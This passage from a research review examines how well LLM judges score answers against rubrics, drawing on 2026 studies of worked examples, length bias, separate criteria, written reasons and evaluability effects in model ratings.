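A grader can't tell from a description such as "good control of grammar" how many mistakes are acceptable. Worked examples, which are answers that already have a score, can show this. They could give a grader the kind of reference point that students in the psychology experiments got from an average or a range.

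In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present evidence that descriptions alone may not be enough. They gave three LLM judges a rubric for essays by English learners, without examples. The judges matched the human label exactly in 14% to 30% of cases, while individual human raters matched the average of the others in 51%. The models also tended to give lower scores. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric did not state.

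Examples can also help a judge through training. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to decide whether a single answer met a criterion. For each training answer, another model wrote a version that deserved the opposite verdict but was meant to match the original in length, style and topic. A third model checked the pair in both orders.

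Adding these pairs to training on single answers raised the average macro-F1 across six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to each possible verdict. Training on the pairs alone produced only 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. The pairs therefore helped most when the judge also practised the task it would later do.

These pairs should discourage a judge from relying on length, because length doesn't reveal which answer meets the criterion. But Zangooei and colleagues measured only accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the preference for padding fell after further training, but their examples taught the judge that padding was bad and may not have made quality easier to recognise.

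### Expertise

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often preferred a longer, weaker document, and professional raters gave more credit for essay length than trainee teachers did. These results are surprising because experts should need fewer cues, just as a local can judge a hotel's price without comparing it with another hotel's. Experts may know more about quality but may also have learned to associate it with length. Separating these effects would require giving experts and novices the same answers with and without padding.

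In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowdworkers were more easily misled about harder misconceptions, but that comparison varied question difficulty rather than the judges' expertise.

For models, general ability is only a rough substitute for expertise. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without the documents needed to check them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.775 to 0.795 with the documents and from 0.565 to 0.587 without them, so a more capable judge did not make up for missing evidence.

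Lin found that reasoning effort made little difference when judges had the official answer. Without that answer, their scores moved away from those given with the full rubric, but moved less when the judges used more effort. Ability may therefore matter more when the prompt doesn't supply a standard. But greater ability doesn't reliably protect judges against cues such as padding. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padding more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

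### Separate criteria and written reasons

Breaking quality into criteria could also make it easier to judge. The November 2026 benchmark *PRIMEAPE* tested this with 12 models and 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The models judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality either all in one call or one criterion per call. The researchers call the first format "joint", meaning that the criteria are judged together. The judges saw two answers in every condition, so the test does not compare joint and separate evaluation in Hsee's sense.

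The table shows the average change in macro-F1, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Without written reasons | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls instead of one call | −0.2 | −3.0 |

| Change to the prompt | All criteria in one call | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a reason before each verdict | +1.4 | −1.5 |

The gain from asking for reasons in a single call came mainly from three weak judges, which also gave more verdicts in a readable form. Six of the other nine judges got worse. In separate calls, asking for reasons reduced performance most on truthfulness, by 4.6 points.

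The judge's reasons were often coherent even when its verdict was wrong. People who checked a sample of its explanations could infer the incorrect verdict from 87% of them and the correct one from only 2%. Writing a reason may therefore help a judge defend a choice without making quality easier to see.

The researchers measured length effects only when judges assessed all the criteria together without giving reasons, so their results don't show whether assessing criteria separately or writing reasons would change the effect. Model judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. This gap was largest for naturalness, at 6.5 points, and smallest for relevance, at 1.4 points. The gap may be smaller for relevance because relevance is easier to judge, but the longer answers also differed in content.

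Other evidence on separating criteria is mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether LLM judges read a whole rubric or one criterion at a time. But *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes verdicts on one criterion changing with the other criteria in the prompt, while the answer stays the same. Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids that problem, but it doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks about a criterion.

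### Do models show evaluability effects at all?

A more basic question is whether comparison makes models more sensitive to values that are hard to judge alone. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household on taxes for cleaner water. Each prompt described one policy at one price, so the study had a separate condition but no joint condition to compare it with.

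The policies covered a local watershed, a distant one of the same size, or a whole region about 25 times larger that included the local one. The researchers estimated how much each model would have the household pay per year. For one type of improvement, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 5 were $1,155 for the local watershed, $462 for the distant one and $1,463 for the region. Adding the rest of the region to the local watershed therefore raised the payment by only $308, less than the payment for the distant watershed alone. People in the original survey were even less sensitive to area, with averages of $316, $165 and $300.

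This resembles the survey in which people would pay about the same to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds. But a limited budget or a stronger interest in local water could also explain the small increase. Showing the policies together would test whether the size of the region was hard to evaluate without a comparison.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) did include both conditions. Models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the outcomes in separate prompts, one at a time with their earlier ratings visible, or all together. The researchers repeated the test with percentage gains and losses on shares.

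They fitted curves in which the rating was proportional to the amount raised to a power, ρ. Doubling the amount doubles the rating if ρ is 1, but raises it by only 15% if ρ is 0.2.

| How the models saw the outcomes | ρ for money | ρ for shares |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings visible | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All together | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

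When each outcome appeared in a separate prompt, the models clearly distinguished gains from losses but responded weakly to their size. When the models saw all the outcomes together, their ratings were almost proportional to the amounts. Students showed the same pattern when they predicted how happy they would be with different sales figures for a poetry book. The model results are the clearest evidence that models can show an evaluability effect, although they concern ratings of money rather than grades.

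In the joint condition, the models also had to give their ratings as a numbered list, which could have encouraged them to spread the ratings across the scale. The middle condition kept the one-at-a-time format and still produced part of the change, so the list format is unlikely to explain all of it. A closer match to the CD-player experiment would show a model one outcome and state that the amounts ranged from £0.20 to £12. If the ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts, stating the range alone would be enough to produce the change.
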